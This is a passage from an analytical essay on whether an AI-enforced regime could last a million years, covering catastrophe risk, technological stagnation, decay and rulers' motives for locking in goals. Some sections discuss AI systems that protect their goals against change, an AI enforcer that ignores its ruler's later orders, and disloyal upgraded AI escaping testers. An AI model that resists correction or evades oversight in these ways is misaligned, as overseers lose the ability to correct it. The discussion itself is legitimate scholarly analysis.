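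The countries in a treaty would also have to last. If ten countries each had an independent 90% chance of surviving a million years, the chance that all ten would survive would be only about 35%. A treaty that could continue after a member collapsed would be safer than one that needed all ten.

Countries wouldn't need a treaty if defence were always much easier than attack. MacAskill notes that past periods when defence had the advantage were temporary, because attackers eventually overcame castles and trenches. A lasting advantage would have to hold until no major weapons were left to invent. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours the attacker, at least in biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Such attacks can cross a border that no army could.

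MacAskill thinks space might favour defenders more. If nobody could conquer a defended star system, whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely. A tyranny could then hold its own systems but couldn't take anyone else's, which would make local tyrannies more durable and a universal one harder to create.

### Alien civilisations

Finnveden and colleagues think the only outsider that could overthrow a dominant institution is an alien civilisation, which might already be stronger than the institution when they meet.

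*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when this could happen. It assumes that life must pass several "hard steps" to produce a civilisation, each of which would usually take longer than its planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n such steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore arise far in the future on long-lived planets, which makes humanity look surprisingly early.

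Hanson and colleagues explain why humanity appeared so early by proposing that "grabby" aliens expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before space filled up. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating the date when humanity appeared as typical. Because we don't see any, they infer that these civilisations expand very fast, since slower ones would be visible long before they arrived. On these assumptions, we might meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Finnveden and colleagues, drawing on a later model, say that even the first sighting is probably billions of years away.

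If the average wait for contact with aliens were a billion years and the risk constant, the chance of contact within a million years would be about 0.1%. With an average wait of 200 million years, it would be about 0.5%. Aliens therefore add little to the risk facing a million-year regime. They are a serious problem for one meant to last forever, as Hanson says in his review for Overcoming Bias, where he puts contact roughly a billion years away.

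These figures rely on our being able to see aliens expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might spread through space without obvious signs. If so, seeing no sign of aliens is weaker evidence that none are nearby.

Contact with outsiders wouldn't necessarily end the regime, which could keep its territory if its defences were strong enough. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. A regime that controlled its own cluster of galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again, but it would first have to last 150,000 times as long as a million years.

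## Could the regime survive natural catastrophes over a million years?

An asteroid or a volcano could destroy a regime that had no human rivals left. *AGI and Lock-in* uses Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant for a million years, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. For a regime to have a 90% chance of surviving natural disasters for that long, its risk per century would have to be nearly ten times lower than humanity's is now, and about a hundred times lower for a 99% chance.

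A regime could also fall in a disaster that humanity survived, so it would have to withstand smaller and more frequent disasters than those Ord's figure covers.

### What would a million years bring?

Super-eruptions, the largest explosive volcanic eruptions, throw out at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018), Rougier, Sparks and colleagues estimate that one happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. A 2004 estimate put the average between 45,000 and 714,000 years, but it drew on the past 36 million years, and erosion and later deposits have hidden many of the older eruptions. Rougier and colleagues used only the past 100,000 years and discarded periods with clearly incomplete records. That left few very large eruptions, so their figure depends partly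 on a curve fitted to smaller ones. The curve implies that about eight very large eruptions from this period are still undiscovered. If some of those never happened, super-eruptions are rarer than estimated.

*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that come near Earth, gives an average of 640,000 years between impacts by asteroids more than 1 km wide. According to *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (2021), asteroids more than 10 km wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hit Earth once every 250 to 500 million years.

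Ice ages have come roughly every 100,000 years for most of the past million years, and sea level has changed by more than 100 metres between the coldest and warmest periods. These changes take millennia, so a regime would have time to move its equipment away from advancing ice or rising seas, though it would have to do so about ten times in a million years.

The Sun threatens electronics much more often. It sometimes emits bursts of fast particles, the strongest of which leave extra radioactive carbon in tree rings. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) lists seven of these extreme events and two possible ones in the past 15,000 years, or roughly one every 1,500 years. It says that such an event today could instantly destroy most spacecraft. Earth's magnetic field gives some protection, but several times in a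 million years it weakens greatly or reverses for a few millennia, during which several extreme events could strike.

Power grids are also vulnerable to magnetic storms, which drive electric currents through the ground and long cables. *Statistical properties of superflares on solar-type stars based on 1-min cadence data* (2015) estimates that currents at least ten times as strong as those of the Carrington event, the great storm of 1859, occur less than once in a few thousand years. There might therefore be up to a few hundred such storms in a million years.

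Astronomers disagree much more about how often the Sun produces superflares, which release far more energy than any flare yet measured on it. Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, examined four years of telescope data on 56,450 Sun-like stars and found 2,889 superflares. They concluded that flares more than ten times as powerful as the Sun's strongest flare of the space age occur about once a century on such stars. But they couldn't rule out a hidden difference between the flaring stars and the Sun. About 30% of the flaring stars have a companion star, which might produce or trigger the flares.

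*Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) argues that the Sun's superflare rate is far lower, because even a strong event recorded in tree rings from AD 774 falls short of a superflare. An extrapolation from the Sun's X-ray flares gives an average interval of at least a million years between superflares. Superflares might also do less damage than their energy suggests, because in simulations of active stars, magnetic fields can hold back the gas that a large flare would otherwise throw into space.

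| Event | Average interval in years | Expected number in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Superflare on the Sun | from 130 to over a million | from 7,700 to less than one |
| Extreme solar particle event | 1,500 | 670 |
| Super-eruption | 17,000 (5,200 to 48,000) | 59 (21 to 190) |
| Ice age | 100,000 | 10 |
| Weakening or reversal of Earth's magnetic field | irregular | several |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 640,000 | 1.6 |
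| Asteroid over 5 km | 33 million | 0.03 |
| Asteroid over 10 km | 250 to 500 million | 0.002 to 0.004 |

### What does humanity's survival show?

Humans have already lived through many of these events. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to put an upper limit on natural extinction risk without listing every hazard. They assumed a constant yearly risk, as in the earlier calculations for regimes. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. They would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long if the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one-in-a-million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. The true yearly risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If we count the whole human genus, about two million years old, the risk that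 would give a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which might make the past look safer than it was. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that our ancestors became able to study their own history after some random length of time. If the extinction risk had been very high, most of the few lineages that survived to gain this ability would have gained it early, so their histories would be short. Our history is long, so allowing for this bias less than doubles the limit in their simplest model.

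The bias would matter much more if science needed at least about 200,000 years to arise. They find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

These limits still allow a high risk of extinction over a million years. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving another million years, and at 1 in 870,000 it would have about a 32% chance. Ord's estimate is equivalent to an annual risk of 1 in a million, only slightly below the strictest of these limits.

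People seem able to survive super-eruptions. Even if super-eruptions accounted for all of the natural risk Ord estimates, each would have only about a 1 in 59 chance of permanently ruining humanity. The most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it, though a short disaster followed by a quick recovery might have left no trace.

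Rarer events could be much worse. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that scientists have linked to mass extinctions, occur every 20 to 30 million years, so the chance of one in a million years is about 3% to 5%. The chance of an impact by an asteroid over 5 km wide is about 3%. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, a regime must keep its total risk to 1%, so it must be able to survive or prevent such events.

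### Why might machines survive better than people?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation could survive nearly all natural catastrophes. Large impacts and eruptions endanger people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust, which can block sunlight for years and kill plants, then the animals that eat them. AI systems don't need food, and they could run on nuclear power or on enough stored energy to last several years. The regime's scattered copies would protect it from local disasters.

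They also expect future technology to detect and deflect asteroids. This seems manageable if the regime doesn't halt technological progress first. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that there are about 830 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide, few enough to track individually, and only one or two are likely to hit in a million years. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres wide and measurably changed its orbit around a larger one. But nobody knows how to stop a super-eruption, and the regime should expect about 59 in a million years.

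Machines can't catch human diseases, but they can catch computer viruses. A regime could stop people from writing these, but a virus might also arise by accident. Biological viruses evolve because errors in copying their genes produce new variants, and digital error correction would prevent almost all such errors. AI systems would still diverge somewhat as they had different experiences, so a harmful bug might spread from one to another. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on supervision and frequent resets to catch it.

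In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill goes further and says that an advanced society could predict and manage almost any environmental risk. His case is convincing for dust from an impact or eruption, because the main danger is starvation, but weaker for hazards that damage electronics.

### Could the regime keep its power and its chips?

Solar storms hardly affect people on the ground, because the atmosphere and magnetic field block most of the radiation. Vasilyev and colleagues note that ancient societies didn't notice even the extreme particle events. Modern humans have lived through well over a hundred of these events, at a rate of one every 1,500 years, but that is no evidence that a power grid would survive one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their limit covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen during human history, and a regime run on electronics would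 face new ones.

Public power grids have existed for only about 140 years. Even if no geomagnetic storm had wrecked them all in that time, the rule of three would show only that the yearly risk was below about 2%. In March 1989, a storm much weaker than the Carrington event shut down Quebec's grid in under two minutes, although engineers restored most of it within nine hours.

To have a 90% chance of surviving 670 extreme solar events, a regime would have to keep the chance that any one of them ends it to about 1 in 6,300. Good engineering might achieve this. The gas cloud that causes a magnetic storm usually takes a day or more to reach Earth, so operators could disconnect long cables before it arrives. The regime could also keep spare transformers and put its most important computers underground. After 5,000 years, it would have about a 96% chance of having been through at least one extreme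 event, and could have fixed whatever failed.

Chips may be a greater weakness than electricity. They wear out, and making new ones takes extremely pure materials, specialised machines and thousands of suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced chips. If a disaster stopped all production and a tenth of the regime's remaining chips failed each year, only about 12% would still work after 20 years. The regime could store spares, but these would only give it more time to rebuild the factories. AI systems need an industrial economy to replace their hardware, while human survivors can raise children without one.

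Disasters might also overlap. Suppose each super-eruption disrupts industry for ten years. The chance of an extreme particle event during any one of those decades is only about 0.7%, but with 59 super-eruptions in a million years, the chance of at least one such overlap is about 32%. A regime planning for a million years could not reasonably ignore this combination, even though a government planning for the next century could.

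The regime could protect itself by building several self-sufficient industrial bases, each with its own mines, power stations and chip factories, so that any one of them could rebuild the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes copying physical resources as well as information. But industry is much harder to copy than a constitution, because a single advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on suppliers around the world. An economy run by AI might be able to afford such bases. Nobody has yet built one that needs no outside supplies, so it is hard to say how reliable they would be.

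### Would the regime's rule survive?

A disaster could kill a regime's subjects but leave its machines intact, or the reverse. In a long volcanic winter, most of the subjects might starve while the machines kept running on nuclear power. Some people would probably survive, because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments to end the species, as *Extinction of the human species* points out. The survivors might be easier to rule if the regime controlled the only stores of food. If everyone died, a regime that existed to dominate people would have nobody left to rule, but an AI whose goals didn't involve people could carry on.

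A solar storm might stop the machines that controlled people but leave the people alive. If the AI enforcers stopped working for three months, people who had never dared to meet could organise, seize weapons and wreck the data centres. Stored copies of the AI might survive, but they couldn't retake the country without electricity and robots. The regime would need a protected reserve of enforcers with its own power supply.

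Past disasters have had mixed effects on dictatorships. After an earthquake destroyed much of Managua in 1972, the ruling Somoza family embezzled foreign aid, which turned many Nicaraguans against them, and rebels overthrew them in 1979. In 2008 a cyclone killed more than 100,000 people in Myanmar, but the military government went ahead with a constitutional referendum days later and stayed in power. These cases fit Kohler's view that disasters are often just triggers.

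A minor asteroid impact could also endanger a regime with nuclear-armed rivals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a country might mistake one for a nuclear attack and retaliate. *NEOMOD 3* puts the average interval between impacts by asteroids over 140 metres wide at about 20,000 years, so roughly 50 would hit Earth in a million years, though most would fall in the ocean.

### Leaving Earth

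Settling other planets would protect a regime from disasters on Earth. A self-sufficient base on Mars could survive an eruption or an asteroid impact on Earth, and the chance that large asteroids would strike both planets in the same century is negligible. But Mars has a thin atmosphere and no global magnetic field, so a base there would be more exposed to solar particles than one on Earth. To protect itself fully from the Sun, the regime would have to settle around other stars.

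Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a civilisation concerned only with survival could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take a few years to arrive. More distant settlements couldn't consult one another. Each would need the same goals and fixed rules for settling any differences if they later met.

Founding many settlements protects the regime only if their goals are stable. If a regime founded 100 settlements, and each had an independent 1% chance of drifting from the original goals, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would drift. That settlement might become the rival the regime had tried to prevent. Founding more settlements therefore makes the regime more likely to survive somewhere, but also more likely to create a rival.

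A regime that stayed on Earth would eventually lose the planet, because the Sun grows brighter as it ages. *AGI and Lock-in* cites predictions that all eukaryotic life, including all plants and animals, will die out in 1 to 2 billion years, and that the Sun will consume Earth in 7 to 8 billion. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, writes that Earth will become uninhabitable in only hundreds of millions of years. Machines might outlast the regime's living subjects by billions of years if they could withstand the heat. But a regime with a 99% chance of surviving each million years would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a billion, so something other than the Sun would almost certainly end it first.

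## Can a regime stay fixed while technology keeps changing?

Inventions have often upset political orders without anyone intending it. Farming let large groups live close together under leaders, and societies that had valued equality came to accept hierarchy. *AGI and Lock-in* uses this example to show how a technology can favour certain values. Groups that hold those values gain influence, and other groups copy what works. Printing instead changed which ideas could reach people, which helped Protestantism spread.

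A regime that wants to last a million years will face weapons, ideas and moral questions that its founders never considered if it permits research. To forbid research, it must police every laboratory and workshop, and it may then lack the tools to deal with some later danger. It could try to avoid these problems by stopping invention altogether, by continuing until nothing major is left to invent, or by staying so far ahead that no invention helps its challengers.

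### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the usual example of a country that abandoned a technology. In the popular account, the Japanese used guns in large numbers in the sixteenth century, then gave them up for more than 200 years. *AGI and Lock-in* takes a version of this story from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Much other writing in English relies on a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who argued that Japan became almost entirely gun-free after 1637.

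Japanese historians reject this account, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. A decree of 1588 ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but in practice it mainly targeted swords and separated warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. In one domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. After a peasant uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his replacement gave them back in 1639.

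The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, had more success in restricting production. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), the shogunate tried from 1607 to confine gunmaking to one town, and paid the gunsmiths there even when they made nothing, so that they wouldn't sell guns in secret. In Sakai, another gunmaking centre, production fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 or fewer a year by about 1700. Even so, Japan probably had 150,000 to 200,000 guns throughout the period.

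Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them. Flintlocks, which use a flint to make a spark, were known there by 1643 but never replaced matchlocks, which need a burning cord. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), describes how the shogunate limited manufacture and possession once the civil wars had ended. Peace also reduced the demand for better weapons. Villagers used guns as farm tools, and warriors carried them in processions.

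These controls lasted about two and a half centuries, but some people got around them. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and set up his own works, which operated until the nineteenth century (MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*). In 1834 Takashima Shūhan, who had bought weapons from Dutch traders, founded a school of gunnery. The government jailed him in 1842 for promoting Western technology. It released him in 1853, after an American squadron under Matthew Perry had shown how far behind Japan was, and by 1856 he was training the shogunate's soldiers (MLIT's *Takashima-Style Cannon*).

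By then the shogunate was too weak to pay for its own rearmament. Galindo García writes that it had to let the regional lords rearm, although some might become too powerful to control. The shogunate fell within 15 years of Perry's arrival.

Japan's controls ended under outside pressure from Perry, which a world government would not face. This supports the view that lasting stagnation requires global power. But the controls were already weakening from within. The shogunate had held back weapons technology but not the rest of the economy. Enomoto notes that the growth of commerce left more people without land in the nineteenth century, and that some became outlaws with illegal guns.

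### Stopping research everywhere

Finnveden and colleagues think the easiest way for a regime to last a million years on Earth would be complete stagnation, which would leave its AI systems with little new to learn. But they doubt that purely technological progress would often change an AI's goals, so they treat a total halt as an extreme option for a regime that never wants to face a dilemma it hasn't already considered.

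Such a regime would have to stop a very large number of people from inventing things. A population of eight billion with 80-year lives has about 100 million births a year, or 100 trillion in a million years. For a 90% chance that none of these people makes a discovery that brings down the regime, each person's chance must average no more than about one in 950 trillion. The regime could lower the risk by watching everyone, keeping the population small, or controlling the chips and laboratories that dangerous research needs. Its inspectors would still have to understand the banned subjects well enough to recognise them, so the regime couldn't erase that knowledge completely.

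The regime must also halt research at the right time. If it stops too early, it may have no trustworthy AI enforcers and no way to deflect asteroids or leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. If it stops too late, somebody may already have invented a weapon it can't contain. It could store copies of AI scientists and restart research in an emergency, but it would then have to cope with new inventions when it was already in trouble.

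Even an unchanging economy can use up its materials. If a regime lost 0.1% of a scarce metal each year and could mine no more, half would be gone in about 700 years. To have half left after a million years, it would have to lose less than one part in 1.4 million a year. A regime that had given up research couldn't develop a substitute, so it would need almost perfect recycling before its research stopped.

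### Reaching the end of invention

A regime could instead let research continue until the world reached technological maturity. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that change would slow before then, because fewer and fewer inventions would be left.

If technology eventually matures instead of producing major inventions endlessly, the risk from new inventions stops accumulating, however long the regime lasts afterwards. Suppose 200 major inventions are left, and each has an independent 1% chance of toppling the regime. The regime would have about a 13% chance of surviving them all. For a 90% chance, the risk from each invention would have to be about 1 in 1,900, which is demanding but much easier than keeping the yearly risk to 1 in 10 million.

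It would be hard to tell when the world had reached technological maturity. If researchers found nothing major for 1,000 years, the rule of three would imply only that the chance of a major invention was probably below 0.3% a year. At that rate, about 3,000 could still be made in the next million years. A thousand years of research by billions of AI scientists would be much stronger evidence than a thousand years of human research, but the AIs might all have overlooked the same possibility.

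Technological maturity would not remove dangerous inventions that already existed. If the most advanced weapons favoured attackers, the regime would have to keep them from everyone else for the rest of its existence. It would also have to deal with new religions, political movements and philosophical arguments, unless researchers had exhausted those too.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that technological maturity might stabilise the world's values even if nobody tried to. They combine maturity with human immortality, easy ways to give AI any goal, and AI systems that are equally capable whatever their goals. Values would then have fewer ways to change, and no set of values would outcompete the rest by making its followers more effective. This could make stability much easier to achieve, but it would not determine which values were in place when change stopped.

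### Staying ahead of every invention

A dominant regime might stay fixed even before technology matures. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a technology's bias towards certain values matters only if rival groups are evenly matched enough for a small advantage to decide who wins. When one group of hunters takes up farming, it may outgrow its neighbours. But if one power controls nearly all the world's armies and factories, it can adopt a new technology on a far larger scale than the people who invented it.

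AI would help a regime stay fixed because an AI's skill at a job depends less on its values than a person's does. A government that despises commerce may struggle to find good merchants, since people who are good at trade often like it. But it could build AI merchants that traded well and still wanted commerce abolished. The regime could then use any profitable invention without adopting the outlook that usually goes with it.

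The argument is convincing for inventions that help large powers most, such as better factories or robots. It is less convincing for weapons that a few people could make, because a pathogen designed in one laboratory might do enormous damage to a much larger power. It is also less convincing for inventions that affect the regime's enforcers. If someone found a way to change the goals of every AI soldier, the regime's larger army would become a danger to it.

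A regime would also take a risk each time it upgraded its own AI. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and having many testers examine each of its decisions. If every upgrade had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a disloyal system that escaped detection, the regime would have about a 90% chance of surviving 100 upgrades. But if it upgraded once a decade for a million years, it would need to reduce the risk per upgrade to about 1 in 950,000 for the same odds. Continued progress is therefore much safer if it eventually stops, either because the technology matures or because the regime deliberately halts it, than if it goes on indefinitely.

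### How fast could the transition be?

MacAskill expects AGI to speed up research so much that the world develops many of the relevant technologies within years or decades. He thinks rulers would respond to new bioweapons and highly persuasive ideologies by building surveillance systems, which could help them keep power.

Nobody knows when this explosion might begin. MacAskill's August 2025 essay for Forethought cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

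Progress might also be uneven. AI could speed up work that is mostly thinking, such as mathematics, more than work that depends on the physical world, because factories and weapons take time to build and test. A regime might therefore face new ideas years before the machines based on them.

A fast transition would give a regime less time to respond to each new technology. If a century of inventions arrived in ten years, a government that took two years to counter a new weapon would face 20 years' worth of inventions in the meantime. But a fast transition would also leave the regime exposed to ordinary political dangers for less time. At the average empire's failure rate, a regime has about a 3% chance of falling in ten years and about a 97% chance of falling in a thousand. Speed would help a regime that already had a secure lead and trustworthy AI, and would be most dangerous to one still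 trying to get them.

### Do regimes without rivals decay?

MacAskill counts the end of competition as a source of stability, because rivals force governments to change. Robin Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* that it could have the opposite effect. He compares systems that improve over time, such as ecosystems and industries with many firms, with systems that tend to decay, such as individual organisms, large computer programs and empires. He fears that a world government would decay too, though he leaves the question open.

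Hanson's clearest example is software. Programmers adapt a program to new machines and new customers, and each change ties together parts that used to be separate. This makes further changes harder, until writing a new program is easier than changing the old one. Legal systems also become more complicated and harder to change. Reorganising a system can help, as when the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law, but Hanson says large programs nearly always need replacing eventually.

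The evidence doesn't show that this kind of decay has to destroy a regime. Hanson cites research finding that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die. He later also cited the study of ageing states by Scheffer and colleagues. But most of those states had neighbours and rivals, so the study suggests that states can weaken with age even when they face competition, and it doesn't show that a lack of competition weakens them.

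*AGI and Lock-in* suggests repeatedly resetting and testing the regime's AI systems as a possible defence. This works well for software that does the same job in the same conditions. An AI guard restored from a perfect copy has no accumulated patches, and the regime can test whether it still recognises an intruder. But if the job changes, a reset also removes anything the guard has learned about the new job.

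Rules and procedures are harder to reset than the AI systems that apply them. Over several centuries, officials might add thousands of exceptions to a short tax law to deal with floods, new industries and digital minds. Resetting the AI tax collector would leave those exceptions in place. Restoring the original law would remove them but bring back the problems they solved. Tests can show that the collector applies the law correctly, but not that the law still raises enough money or does what the regime's founders wanted.

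To detect that kind of decay, a regime needs some measure of how well it governs. Competition provides a crude one, because a badly run country may be defeated in war, or its most skilled workers may leave. A regime without rivals could simulate crises, or try different procedures in different provinces and compare the results. It would also have to act on what it found, even if that meant abolishing a powerful ministry. AI officials with no careers to protect might accept this more readily than human officials do.

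The defence is therefore strongest for a regime that has stopped changing, because it meets few new cases and has little reason to add exceptions. A regime that is still adopting inventions will need new rules, and will find it harder to tell useful changes from decay.

A dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, *A Brief Chat on World Government*, explains how decay could end a regime that nobody was trying to overthrow. Without rivals, an organisation may decline until it is barely competent enough to survive, able to cope with one crisis but not with two at once. If serious crises began once a century on average and lasted five years, a new one would begin during an old one about every 2,000 years, or 500 times in a million years. To last that long, a regime would have to keep a large margin of competence that it hardly ever needed.

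Hanson has since described how a world government might avoid decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers one that uses futarchy, his proposal to choose policies by betting on which would best achieve agreed goals. He thinks that choosing goals incompatible with a collapse of civilisation might be enough to prevent one. He now worries most about a competent world government with bad values, because it might not decay.

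## Why would rulers lock in the goals they have now?

The most general reason for rulers to lock in a goal is that people are more likely to achieve it if someone keeps pursuing it. A queen who wants a temple in every village will get more temples if she still wants them in ten years and her heirs want them after her. She therefore has a reason to keep herself and her heirs from changing their minds, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

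The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, argues that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its goals for this reason. He imagines a system that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. From then on, it would work against what it used to want. He allows a few unusual exceptions. A system might change its goals if one of them is about its own goals, if it can save space by deleting parts of a very long goal that it never expects to use, or if a visible desire for revenge would make its enemies less likely to attack.

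Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put this argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the rewriting and judges the future by its current goals. To see why the second condition matters, let V₀ score the state of the world by the queen's present goal, and let Vₜ score it by whatever goal she has in year t. If she wants to maximize the total of V₀ over all future years, she will protect her love of temples. If she wants to maximize the total of Vₜ, her best plan is to start wanting something easy, such as villages without temples.

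Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require anyone to keep a goal, because someone who drops a goal no longer has it by the time she fails at it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the critic says, she goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and doesn't do what it depends on. The critic seems right about most rulers, because their goals concern what happens in the world, and a queen who wants temples doesn't get them by ceasing to care about them.

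The argument is strongest for an ideal agent that knows exactly what it wants. New facts change its plans but not its final goals. People seldom know what they want that precisely, and they expect to learn more about it. A ruler who bans a religion at 40 may suspect that he will think differently at 60 and that his later view will be right.

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 70% chance that his present goals are the ones he would choose after 50 years of reflection. If he waits and is still in power, he expects a 95% chance of choosing well. If losing power counts as total failure, waiting is better unless his risk of losing power in those 50 years is above about 26%. The risk would be about 15% at the average empire's failure rate, so he should wait, but over 90% at the rate of a typical modern autocracy, in which case he should lock in his goals at once. However, a ruler with AI enforcers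 reliable enough to preserve his goals could probably also use them to stay in power, which would reduce his need to hurry.

### Do the particular motives call for permanence?

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, and MacAskill's essay for Forethought describe more specific motives. Some of these would lead a ruler to want security for only a few decades.

One reason is to stay safe during rapid change. Rulers who made society more stable only to survive an AI-driven upheaval could allow more change once it was over.

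A ruler who expected to live indefinitely would want security for longer. MacAskill points out that such a ruler would need no ideology to want this, because he would go on enjoying the benefits of power himself, and his AI advisers would tell him how to keep it. This motive requires only that his own safety and comfort be permanent. He could change the official religion every century without losing anything he cared about. He might even retire, if he trusted the new rulers to protect him.

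Fear of rivals could also last indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that failing to lock in one's values might seem reckless, because a liberal would fear a later fascist takeover, and a fascist would fear communism or liberal democracy. This fear is reasonable as long as some rival might lock in its own values. But a society could keep rivals out while leaving most of its own goals open to change. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues note that many groups would want to permanently prevent the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation, since even one use would be too many. A permanent ban on a few weapons would settle very little else, though.

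A richer regime could pay for permanence with a smaller share of its economy. A security system that cost $1 trillion a year would take 1% of a $100 trillion economy, but only 0.01% of an economy a hundred times larger. For most rulers, this removes an objection to permanence but doesn't give them a reason to want it. A ruler would have a reason if he could always use more resources for his goal and cared about the distant future as much as the present. Most of the resources he could ever use are in space, so Finnveden and colleagues think he would consider it critical to spend money on long-term stability.

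Two powers might accept a partial lock-in by having AI systems enforce a treaty between them, because both would benefit from avoiding a war. MacAskill says such treaties need not last indefinitely. However, a fixed end date would give each side a reason to rearm shortly before it. The powers could avoid this by setting no end date and agreeing that any of the treaty's terms could be changed, but only if both consented.

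A ruler who wants only a few more decades in power may want a few more when those are over, so lock-in escape velocity could begin without anyone planning for eternity. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group unsure of its values could first make society stable in other ways, then grow more confident over hundreds of years, so that its values became locked in gradually rather than on a particular day.

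A regime that renewed its hold every 30 years would have about 33,000 opportunities to stop in a million years. For a 90% chance that no ruler ever loosened that hold, the chance of loosening it at each renewal would have to be about 1 in 316,000. Human rulers are unlikely to be so consistent, so for the regime to last, one of them would probably have to take the choice away from himself and his successors at some point.

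MacAskill's historical evidence mostly concerns what rulers have done to other people. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. These rulers used force to fix what their subjects believed, but none of them tried to make it impossible to change their own minds.

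### What would a ruler give up?

A ruler who discounts the future may see little point in a million-year regime. If he cares 1% less about each year than about the year before, more than 99% of his concern falls within the next 500 years, so he would give up almost nothing to make a 500-year regime permanent. A ruler who cares only about his own comfort has no reason to sacrifice anything for what happens after his death.

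A ruler who does care about the distant future has a different problem, because if nobody can change the regime's goals, he can't either. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who accepts this kind of constraint. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as a corrupted later self and not as the man who asked for the promise. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document. She refuses, because she believes the man who could release her from the promise no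 longer exists.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) objects that this reasoning undermines itself. If the older man is a different self who can't release the wife, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps her promise no longer binds her. Finally, the husband has lost only his socialism and still has many of his memories and character traits, so he may still have some right to release her.

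Beck's objections are about what the couple owe each other, and an AI could enforce a ruler's orders whether or not those objections are right. Suppose a dictator of 40 orders an AI to ban private trade for ever and to ignore him if he changes his mind. At 60, with the country starving, he begs it to lift the ban. The AI keeps enforcing it, whether or not he had any right to impose it at 40. Lenin legalised private trade three years after suppressing it, which such a system would have prevented.

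Few rulers would distrust their older selves as much as the nobleman did. He expected wealth to corrupt him, but a man confident enough to impose his ideals on a whole country probably expects to grow wiser. A ruler who did see his distant self as a stranger would have less reason to secure its comfort, so self-interest over a long life would motivate him less.

### Closed to everyone but the ruler

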